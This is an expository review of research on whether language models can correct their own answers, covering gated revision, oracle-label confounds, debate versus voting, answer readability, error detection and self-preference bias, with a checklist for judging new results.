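A model could try to revise only the answers that revision is likely to improve. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) first tested this idea in *Confidence Matters* on 100 GSM8K questions. Over repeated runs, GPT-3.5 answered 87 consistently and 13 inconsistently. After it was prompted to find problems with its answers, its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.4% on the consistent group and rose from 27.7% to 39.2% on the inconsistent group. With only 13 questions in that group, the increase is about 1.5 more correct answers per run. The rise also fits the break-even rule, since the inconsistent group started with much lower accuracy.

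The If-or-Else prompt told the model to keep its answer if it was very confident and update it otherwise. If the two answers differed, another prompt asked the model to choose the better one. Without this last step, accuracy fell in two of the 20 combinations of four models and five text benchmarks, but with it, accuracy rose in all 20. The average gain with this step ranged from 0.5 points for Mistral-Medium to 3.4 for an older version of GPT-3.5.

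Li and colleagues conclude that models can assess their own confidence. But in their self-assessment test, a model counts as confident whenever it keeps its answer, so the test does not measure confidence separately from the decision to revise. The better scores could also come from a prompt that simply discourages changes.

Zhang instead trained a separate classifier, called a gate, to decide whether the model should revise its first answer. The gate uses features of that answer, such as its token probabilities, its length and whether it has the right format. Because the gate runs before the model writes a second answer, it can also save computation.

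On BoolQ, always revising lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only when the gate allowed it raised accuracy to 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, accuracy with the gate was 43.6%, only 0.6 points higher than with always revising. On Corr2Cause, always revising gave Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B a large gain, but with the gate its accuracy stayed at 56.1%.

Zhang then had a program choose between never revising, always revising and using the gate for each combination of model and benchmark. The chosen policy did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations, compared with 39 for always revising. This is promising, but Zhang calls the results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every gate was tested on different questions from those used to build it.

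Confidence is an imperfect guide to whether a model should revise, because a doubtful answer may stay wrong after revision and a confident one may be at no risk of changing. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 25,870 factual questions. The models revised using retrieved Wikipedia passages, so this was not intrinsic self-correction. In one case, the model had correctly named Anne Boleyn as the second wife of Henry VIII. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model switched its answer to her.

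The researchers trained one classifier to predict whether the first answer was right and another to predict whether revision would correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. For Llama 3.1 8B, using the second classifier to decide when to revise gave higher accuracy on average, but only by 0.2 to 0.7 points. It beat always revising by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but still let through 38–46% of the harmful revisions. When the model could also write a fresh answer from the same passages without seeing its draft, choosing between the draft and the fresh answer was about two points more accurate than choosing between the draft and its revision.

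## Which gains remain after a fair comparison

A second pass can raise a model's score even if the model finds no errors. The experiment may have used the answer key, given the self-correction loop more attempts than the rival method, or put an instruction in the second prompt that the first one lacked. The first answer may also have been right but in a form the scoring program could not read. Huang and colleagues identified the first three problems in 2023, and later work has measured the fourth.

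### Results that depended on the answer key

Huang and colleagues ran the critique-and-revise prompts from RCI and Reflexion both with and without oracle labels to decide when to stop the loop. The table gives accuracy in per cent after up to two rounds.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With oracle labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
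| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 initially got 24.1% of the problems wrong. The experiment used the answer labels to limit revision to those problems, so the model could not spoil any correct answers, and it repaired about a third of the wrong ones. Without the labels, it spoiled more answers than it repaired.

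Even the repaired third may overstate the value of criticism, since a fresh attempt at a failed problem sometimes succeeds too. To isolate the effect of the critique, an experimenter could give plain resampling the same labels and count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Kamoi and colleagues note that some studies of code generation use this baseline, called pass@k.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA collapsed to 38.1% in the first round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's plausible wrong options, which can lead a model told to find problems to switch answers. More neutral wording reduced the loss but did not produce a gain. With three other feedback prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost 0.5 to 3.5 points on GSM8K after one round. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%.

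These figures are for models from 2023, and some come from small samples. GPT-4 answered 200 GSM8K questions, so its fall from 95.5% to 89.0% means 13 fewer correct answers.

### Debate compared with a vote

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The method resembles self-critique, but it also produces several answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote among answers produced without debate.

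Huang and colleagues repeated an earlier debate experiment on the full GSM8K test set, using three copies of GPT-3.5. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate reached 83.2% after one round and 83.0% after two, slightly above the 82.5% for a vote among three answers, the baseline in the original experiment. But one round of debate takes six responses, and a vote among six independent answers scored 85.3%. Two rounds take nine responses, and a vote among nine scored 88.2%.

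*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) extended the comparison to seven benchmarks and several forms of debate. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the initial answers averaged 76.9%, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Voting scored higher even though the debates began with the same number of answers and then generated more.

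The Qwen result depends heavily on one benchmark, a set of arithmetic problems on which the vote scored 99% and the form of debate with the highest average across benchmarks scored 76%. Without that benchmark, this form of debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points. Debate therefore did not always score below the vote, but its extra responses improved accuracy little or not at all.

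Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat each copy's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. Suppose the weights add up to *S* and a share *p* of them is on the right answer. The copy then reads *N* answers and adds one unit of weight to an option each time it appears. If the writers of those answers are on average as likely to be right as the reader, about *Np* of the answers will be right, and the reader's expected belief in the right answer becomes

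$$\frac{Sp + Np}{S + N} = p.$$

For example, suppose a copy has 6 of its 10 units on the right answer and reads five other answers, of which three are right on average. It then has an average of 9 units out of 15 on the right answer, which is still 60%. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Individual debates may move towards the truth or away from it, but on average they do neither. A vote, by contrast, usually becomes more reliable as the number of independent answers grows.

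The proof assumes that copies count answers without weighing the arguments for them. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, contrast it with a rival analysis in which debate can beat a vote. This requires at least one copy to start with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative, and the others to shift towards it when they read it. The disagreement is therefore about whether models can recognise a better argument. The experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that, in most cases, these two small models don't do so often enough to make debate worthwhile.

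### Revising or starting again in newer models

Reasoning models can re-examine their work at much greater length than GPT-3.5 could, so the old comparisons might no longer apply. Two recent studies reached opposite conclusions, largely because they matched the methods differently.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. In the parallel method, a model solved each problem several times independently, and the most common answer was taken as the final one. In the sequential method, the model saw one or all of its earlier solutions before answering again, for up to eight solutions. With the same number of solutions, the parallel method did better, especially for Alibaba's Qwen3 and for smaller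 models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It also did better for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The instruction "Please re-answer" also worked better on these problems than a request to find and fix errors. With the longer request, the Qwen3 models sometimes became less accurate as the chain continued. The two prompts worked about equally well for programming.

Gu and colleagues then tested three explanations for the gap. The vote was not the main cause, because sequential answers still lagged when the researchers applied the same vote to them. Prompt length was not the main cause either. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about 62% of a set of programming problems, and adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the prompt made no clear difference.

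The best-supported explanation was a lack of variety. Successive solutions resembled one another more than independent ones did, and models wrote much shorter reasoning when they could see an earlier solution. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its seventh and eighth answers to a counting problem, with almost the same argument both times, when the right answer was 735. Such a revision is less useful than a new sample because it repeats the earlier mistake.

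Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions but not the number of tokens. Because the other method's reasoning was shorter, the parallel method probably used more computation. Their result supports drawing several independent solutions, but it does not show how much of the advantage would remain at equal token counts.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, did set equal token budgets and found the reverse. They tested five open models on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model wrote three, six or nine solutions, either independently or in a chain, and a vote among the solutions gave the final answer. The chain scored higher in 43 of 45 set-ups. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where six chained solutions scored 76.7% and six independent ones scored 30.0%.

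The token limit may explain much of that gap. Sharma and Chopra allowed 4,096 tokens per solution, which is short for a hard competition problem, and used the second prompt to have the model continue its analysis. If the limit cut off a solution, the model could finish it at the next step of the chain, whereas each independent attempt started over and might hit the same limit. The advantage was much smaller in many of the GPQA-Diamond tests, and for Kimi-K2 it was only one to three points. The paper also gives different scores for some of the same sequential set-ups, up to ten points apart.

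The study by Gu and colleagues is the better guide to models with room to finish their reasoning. Sharma and Chopra's result is still useful when each call has a tight token limit, because continuing an unfinished solution then makes more sense than discarding it. A decisive test would count the tokens each method actually used and give every attempt enough room to finish. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

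### Instructions missing from the first prompt

Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt in Self-Refine's constrained generation task did not clearly tell the model to use all of the given words. The feedback prompt, however, told it to identify the missing words, so the revision was based on a more complete description of the task than the first attempt.

They repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on this benchmark, called CommonGen-Hard. With the original prompts, the share of required words that appeared in the text rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after seven model calls. They then added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that included all the words. A single call now reached 81.8%, and applying the original feedback and revision prompts to this draft lowered the score to 75.1%.

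The large gain that Self-Refine reported on this task is therefore weak evidence that the model could find its own omissions. The experiment used GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 would have performed with the clearer prompt, but the same flaw affects both comparisons.

Kamoi and colleagues found related problems in other studies. Some of the worked examples in Self-Refine's first prompts did not match the task, although those in its later prompts did. In studies of harmful replies, researchers often told the model to avoid harm only when they asked it to revise. Other systems searched the web to check a draft but not to write it, although the results could have improved the draft too.

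To avoid this, Kamoi and colleagues propose starting from the "best-possible initial response", where the first attempt can use any information or tool available to the later steps. Code execution is an acceptable exception because a program has to exist before anyone can run it. If researchers train a model to revise, they should also train it to produce good first answers.

### Answers that only became readable

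Benchmarks usually use a program to extract the final answer from a model's text. If the model reaches its token limit before stating an answer, or states it in an unexpected form, the program finds nothing and marks the question wrong. A second pass gives the model another chance to write an answer that the program can read.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate this effect from changes in the answers themselves. For each question, the program can read both answers, only the first, only the second, or neither. The total change in accuracy is then exactly

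$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recover}} + \Delta_{\text{loss}}.$$

- Δ_content covers questions where both answers are readable. It is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right, minus the share that went from right to wrong.
- Δ_recover is the share where the first answer was unreadable and the second was readable and right.
- Δ_loss is minus the share where the first answer was right and the second was unreadable.

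If both answers to a question are unreadable, the question counts as wrong both times, so it contributes nothing. The researchers applied the formula to small models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and to Google's Gemma-4-12B. Four of the 29 results, in percentage points, show how much the parts can differ. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA consists of short factual questions.

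| Model and benchmark | Total | Content | Became readable | Became unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH | +10.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

The 2B model appeared to gain eight points from a second pass, but among questions where both answers were readable, it made more correct answers wrong than it fixed. The same model had appeared to lose 5.3 points on MMLU with an earlier set of prompts, which often left too little room for the revised answer. On TriviaQA, however, a small gain did come from better answers.

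We can't tell from the formula alone what happened to the unreadable answers. A model may have reached the right answer but failed to state it properly, or it may have run out of tokens halfway through and needed the second pass to solve the rest.

Chen and colleagues kept the models' existing text and added a short cue for the final answer. They then used constrained decoding, which blocks every token that does not fit a permitted format, so for a multiple-choice question the model could write only one of the option letters. This made both the first and second answers readable without another round of reasoning. If the original gain came from readability, it should now shrink towards the part that came from changes in content.

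For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, about two thirds of the way to the content estimate of 0.8. The researchers ran the test on 14 combinations of model and benchmark and report that it closed a median of 71% of the gap. The abstract gives this figure for all 14, but it matches the median for the six combinations in which at least 8% of the first answers were unreadable. The remainder may be real improvement on those questions, or the cue itself may have helped the models reach an answer.

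Formatting may also explain some published gains. Chen and colleagues ran the If-or-Else protocol, which asks a model to revise its answer only if it is not confident, on two Qwen3.5 models. GSM8K accuracy went from 81.8% to 81.5% for the 4B model and from 89.5% to 88.2% for the 9B model, while the content of the answers barely changed. The protocol marks the final answer with a pair of hash signs, which these models also use for headings. The protocol's original gain was on a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, so nobody can check whether formatting contributed to it.

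The evidence for large models is much weaker. Chen and colleagues also tested Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B and found total gains of 8.0 to 27.5 points, with a net content change of zero in all five tests. But between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, and four of the five tests would have failed the main experiment's 25% limit. The provider withdrew Hy3 during the study, leaving 153 of the planned 200 MMLU questions and no MATH results. The constrained-decoding test covered neither model. Because so many answers were unreadable, the token limit was probably too low for these models, and the zero net changes are little evidence of whether they can correct their reasoning.

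### When a loop is worth using anyway

A method can be useful without demonstrating self-correction. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish three claims: that a model can improve its best answer unaided, that it can do so with outside help, and that the final output is better than other methods produce. The third claim may be the only one that matters to someone choosing a method. Testing it requires a comparison with strong alternative methods, but the first answer doesn't have to be strong.

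The cause of a gain still affects which method needs the least compute. If revision helps because the first prompt omitted a requirement, adding it to that prompt saves several calls. If revision helps because answers were unreadable, a short request for the final answer may be enough. Chen and colleagues took GSM8K solutions from Qwen3.5-4B whose answers were unreadable and added a phrase introducing the final answer. The model then gave the right answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% for the full revision. On MMLU, however, the full revision recovered more correct answers.

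Loops are easier to justify for essays and dialogue replies, where a vote is hard to apply. Huang and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to reasoning. They accept that models can revise for style or safety, where judging a response may be easier than finding an error in a proof. Revision can also produce an answer that appears in none of the samples a vote would choose from, although the repetition that Gu and colleagues observed makes this less likely.

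A model can also combine the two approaches. *Learning to Refine* (2025) distinguishes revising one answer repeatedly from having a model read several parallel answers and write a new one. It also points to evidence that a majority vote is not always the best way to combine parallel answers.

Yoa and colleagues reduce the number of tokens used by debating selectively. One model answers alone, and the program accepts the answer if the model's token probabilities indicate enough confidence. Otherwise, another agent challenges the answer and the first model revises it. The first model gets more help only if it is still uncertain. They report accuracy comparable to that of full debate, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single answer. Their proof that this improves accuracy assumes that consultation does no net harm when the other agent has nothing correct to offer, so a user would still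 need to measure how often it does harm.

### A checklist for new results

The following questions combine the requirements that Kamoi and colleagues set out with the checks that the later experiments suggest.

1. Does any step use the correct answer? The stopping rule is the usual place, and Huang and colleagues warn that papers sometimes mention labels only in less prominent sections.
2. Did the first attempt have the same instructions, examples and tools as the revision? If not, the gain may disappear with a better first prompt.
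3. Does the paper compare the loop with a vote or another strong method at equal cost? Equal numbers of answers can hide unequal numbers of tokens, and a tight limit can favour whichever method gets to continue.
4. How many answers were unreadable before and after revision? If the share changed, the paper should report the content part separately and, where possible, repeat the scoring with constrained decoding.
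5. How many right answers did revision spoil? A net gain can conceal a harm rate that would be unacceptable in use.
6. Did the researchers test error detection directly? An improved final answer does not establish that the critique found the mistake.
7. Did they choose the prompt, confidence threshold or voting rule before looking at the test results? Picking the best of several afterwards makes chance look like improvement.
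8. How many questions account for the gain? On a 30-problem AIME test, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

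## Whether models can find their own errors

A revised answer shows little about whether the model found its mistake. In one problem about gift bags, for example, GPT-3.5 corrected its total but described its error incorrectly. Some researchers therefore test three skills separately: recognizing that an answer contains an error, finding the step where the error occurs, and fixing it.

### Detecting, locating and fixing

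*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,186 worked solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the five, at least three people read each solution and marked the first wrong step. These readers almost always agreed, though they had no special expertise.

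While sorting the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity", PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step but restored it in the final answer, which was right. A solution can therefore contain a mistake and still score as correct.

Five models had to name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy, 52.9%, when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, reached at most 24.7%. Results varied widely between puzzles. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about each step, it scored 90.7% on swapped objects and 10.3% on logical deduction. Checking step by step also made models worse at recognising solutions without mistakes, perhaps because each extra verdict is another chance to flag a correct step.

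The models also had trouble telling whether the final answer was wrong. Tyen and colleagues counted any reported mistake as a prediction that the answer was wrong, and scored these predictions with F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. About 85% of the answers were wrong, so always predicting an error would have scored 78. GPT-4 scored higher than that in 10 of 15 combinations of puzzle and prompt, and PaLM 2 in only one.

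The researchers tested error correction separately by supplying the location of the first mistake. PaLM 2 went back to that step, wrote a different version of it and continued from there. The table compares the percentage of wrong answers that became right with the percentage when PaLM 2 restarted from a randomly chosen step.

| Puzzle | Restart at the true mistake | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
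| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Swapped objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |

Knowing where the mistake was clearly helped, and Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. But most wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle, so fixing mistakes is a weakness too. Restarting also spoiled some right answers (6.7% of them on the swapped-objects puzzle), because a solution with a wrong step can still end correctly. Given the rates at which restarting corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones on that puzzle, a model that started with accuracy above about 87% would get worse, even if it knew exactly where its mistakes were. This estimate is rough because each puzzle had only 45 right answers.

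Mathematics teachers often have to find the first wrong step in a student's solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle with this task even when they can see a reference solution. Models therefore have difficulty finding errors in other people's work as well as their own.

### Whether stronger models make harder errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured the same three skills on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model reviewed only its own wrong answers. In one condition, it first guessed where its error was and then received that guess as a hint.

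| Model | First accuracy | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with its own hint | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) | 6 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 114 (68%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) | 90 (61%) |

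DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate model, fixed the smallest share of its errors when given no hint. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Li's "error depth hypothesis" is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong method, which are harder to fix than arithmetic slips. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's.

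The sample is too small to establish the paradox. DeepSeek fixed 5 of 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate (6% to 35%) contains all of GPT-3.5's (20% to 34%). The models also classified their own errors, so the evidence for the explanation depends on the ability being tested. Li writes that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek fixed more errors with hints than without.

In the GSM8K figures from Yang and colleagues, more accurate models also generally had lower recovery rates, although the least accurate model had the lowest of all. The general pattern may be a selection effect, since a strong model has already solved the easy problems and the errors left for it to revise come from the hard ones.

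A model can fix errors that it fails to detect. Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 errors but identified only 15 when asked whether the answers were correct. It must have fixed at least 28 answers that it had judged correct, presumably by solving the problems again. The detection rates are hard to interpret because every answer in the test was wrong. A model that called every answer incorrect would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to call answers incorrect regardless of whether they are.

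### The generation-verification gap

A proper test of checking has to include right answers as well. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had a model write 128 answers to each question and then judge them. They define the generation-verification gap as the improvement from giving more weight to the answers the model rates highly. If *J* is the average score, *f* the model's original mix of answers and *f*[*w*] the mix after weighting by its own judgements, then

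$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f).$$

In most of their experiments, the weighting was a filter that kept only the answers above a threshold. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are right, and the model approves 45 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 60% (45/75), so the gap is 10 percentage points.

More generally, let *a* be the original accuracy, *t* the share of right answers the model approves and *u* the share of wrong answers it approves. Accuracy after filtering is

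$$\frac{at}{at + (1-a)u},$$

which is higher than *a* only if *t* is greater than *u*. A model that approves 95% of its right answers gains nothing from checking if it also approves 95% of its wrong ones.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the example above, the relative gap is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

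The measured gaps were modest. For Qwen-2-72B, each of three checking methods raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it by 3.65 points. When models rated their answers out of ten, every model gave ten more often than any other score. When the checking model stayed the same, the gap shrank as the answering model got stronger, which fits the idea that better models make errors that are harder to spot.

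On 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, the gap was below one point for every size of Qwen-2, including a 72B model that answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. Chain-of-Verification did produce gains, but its checking questions differed from the original request, whereas checking a single trivia answer usually means asking the same question again.

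A model may be unable to check an answer even when the check is mathematically easy. Checking a completed sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers, but on four-by-four grids, Qwen-2 models of up to 7B parameters gained nothing from filtering their answers. Only the largest models benefited, with Qwen-2-72B going from 8.8% to about 26%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sampled several answers from a model, asked it to pick the best, and compared the score of the chosen answer with that of one drawn at random. The chosen answers scored statistically significantly higher in only 2 of 56 tests, by 2.1 and 3.2 points. On GSM8K, choosing raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 93.6% to 94.3% but lowered Llama-2-70B-Chat's from 42.5% to 36.6%.

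These results conflict less than the papers' framing suggests. Both papers found small gains in the stronger models. Jiang and colleagues could not rule out chance in most individual tests, but their strongest models had positive differences on almost every benchmark. A model with weak judgement can also benefit more easily from filtering 128 answers than from identifying the single best one.

A further experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps to explain why the gains are so small. When they replaced the wrong candidates with obviously bad ones, such as the answer to a different trivia question or a number a hundred times too large, models chose much better. Models' own errors are harder for them to reject because the models assign them high probability.

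### Plans that fail the rules

Blocksworld is a standard planning test in which stacks of blocks must be rearranged one move at a time. Anyone can check a plan by following the moves and seeing whether each is allowed. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), GPT-4 wrote plans, checked them and tried again if it found a fault. It ended with valid plans for 55 of 100 problems, and it had approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans. When a conventional plan-checking program checked the plans instead, GPT-4 ended with valid plans for 88 problems.

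Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, found the same weakness in graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at verifying a colouring than at producing one. Repeated prompting improved its results, but the content of the criticism made little difference, which suggests that the gains came from more attempts.

Both studies used a 2023 model, and *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that intrinsic self-critique can improve planning. The early failures are good evidence that a model may approve a flawed plan even when it could check the plan by following simple rules, but they don't show that this limit is permanent.

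### The same error under another name

Models might be able to detect an error in other text but miss the same error in their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting identical errors either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model wrote a new reply. The simplest errors were statements like "1 + 1 = 3". Others were faulty steps in GSM8K solutions and real mistakes from model-written mathematics.

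Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

For example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer to the simplest questions 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's text and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own, a blind spot of 57%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, meaning that their success rate was 64.5% lower for errors in their own text than for the same errors in the user's.

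Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without further training. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, tested with its reasoning mode off, rose from 11.7% to 86.8%. The models must therefore have had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and Tsui attributes this largely to examples of correction in their training data.

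Part of the effect probably arises because a wrong statement in a user's message invites correction, while nobody asked the model to review its own unfinished reply. The blind spot therefore measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted, and is weaker evidence of what it does when a user asks it to look for mistakes. Every item also contained an error, so the experiment could not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct step.

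The result is also much weaker for natural errors than for planted ones. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. A different prompt might have uncovered more, so these figures are a lower bound on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch.

### Flagging an error and getting the answer right

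Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to isolating the effect of the label. They inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only the problems where the model continued without objecting. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory.

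The best external label significantly raised the rate of explicit correction, in which the model names the claim and rejects it, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type. The increases in those 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine remained significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and each combination had only 30 problems. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim in 16.7% of cases when the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 70.0% when it also appeared as a memory entry.

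Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised explicit correction only to 23.3%, so repetition was not the main cause. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors did no better, and two of the three lowered the rate. The role did not fully explain the effect either, since a system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" reached 30.0%, compared with 40.0% for a plain wrapper with no role. The model seems to respond both to what the label means and to who supposedly wrote the text.

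A model can also give the right answer without pointing out the earlier error. In the audit without an external copy, Qwen2.5-72B named the error in only 16.7% of cases but gave the right final answer in 76.7%. It often recalculated the result without mentioning that the earlier figure was wrong. With the memory label, its accuracy rose only to 80.0%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant. The method may be useful to someone who needs a record of mistakes, but the experiment gives no good evidence that it produces better answers.

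Chen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, on problems the model had solved correctly. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim as its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim had an external label, the same rate as with no planted claim. Adding an instruction to treat its memory as true and not verify it raised the rate for externally labelled claims to 70%.

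### Favouring one's own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found evidence that models prefer their own writing when judging finished work, which is different from relying on a claim because it appears in their own reasoning. Models scored their own summaries above those of other models and people, even where human judges saw no difference in quality. The researchers also trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own text, and found that the preference grew with this ability.

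Such a bias could make a model approve too many of its first answers, but it would not necessarily make the model prefer a revision, because the model wrote both versions. When Jiang and colleagues repeated five of the Self-Refine tasks, models preferred the newer version to the older one in 46.5% to 58.7% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Self-preference is a particular problem when a model judges the results, as one did for several of Self-Refine's largest gains.

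### Signals that the critique leaves out

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in its answer without a written critique by asking it whether the answer is true and reading the probability it assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this with models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The larger models were well calibrated on many tasks, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers they gave a 70% probability of being true were right. The models' estimates improved when they saw several of their own sampled answers before judging one.

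Good calibration doesn't always help a model find its errors. If a model is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. PaLM-540B had a similar problem in the self-consistency experiments.

Song and colleagues compared filtering a model's answers by the probability it gives the word "Correct" with filtering them by its yes-or-no verdict after written reasoning. For Qwen-2-1.5B, the probability filter raised accuracy by 5.3 points and the verdict filter by 1.3. For the 72B model, the gains were 2.4 and 2.5 respectively. Smaller models may have information about their errors that is missing from their written verdicts, although the stricter cut-off that a numerical score allows could also explain the difference. For several medium-sized models, some versions of the probability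 filter gave no gain, while the verdict filter did.

Researchers can also look for signs of error in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text and uses to predict the next token. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to predict from these activations whether an answer was right. The classifiers worked best on activations from the tokens containing the answer itself. In some cases, they favoured the right answer even though the model consistently wrote a wrong one. But a classifier trained on one kind of task often failed on another, so the activations do not seem to contain one general marker of truth.

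Tsui averaged the difference between a model's activations when an error was in its own output and when the same error came from the user. Shifting the activations towards the user-error state made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of the errors planted in their own output, while a shift in a random direction generally had little effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way. Chen and colleagues tried to predict from a summary of Qwen2.5-72B's final layer whether the model would reject a claim, and did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Their test covered only 30 problems and could have missed a signal in earlier layers.

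### A missing ability or an unused one

The experiments with planted errors are the best evidence that models have an ability they fail to use. A model that corrects an error in a user's message but ignores the same error in its own must have the knowledge needed to correct it. But the model might never have made the planted error itself. Such an error may conflict with what the model would otherwise have written, making it easier to recognise than the model's own errors once something prompts a check.

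A model is likely to miss a natural error on review because the cause of the error, such as a misreading of the question, is still present, even if the answer is attributed to someone else. That would explain why relabelling recovered so few natural errors in Tsui's tests, and why models could reject absurd alternatives but not their own plausible mistakes. For these errors, a missing ability is the better explanation, at least in the small models tested. The results from activations allow for exceptions, but they depend on a classifier trained on many answers marked right or wrong, and the model has no such labels when it reviews its own work.

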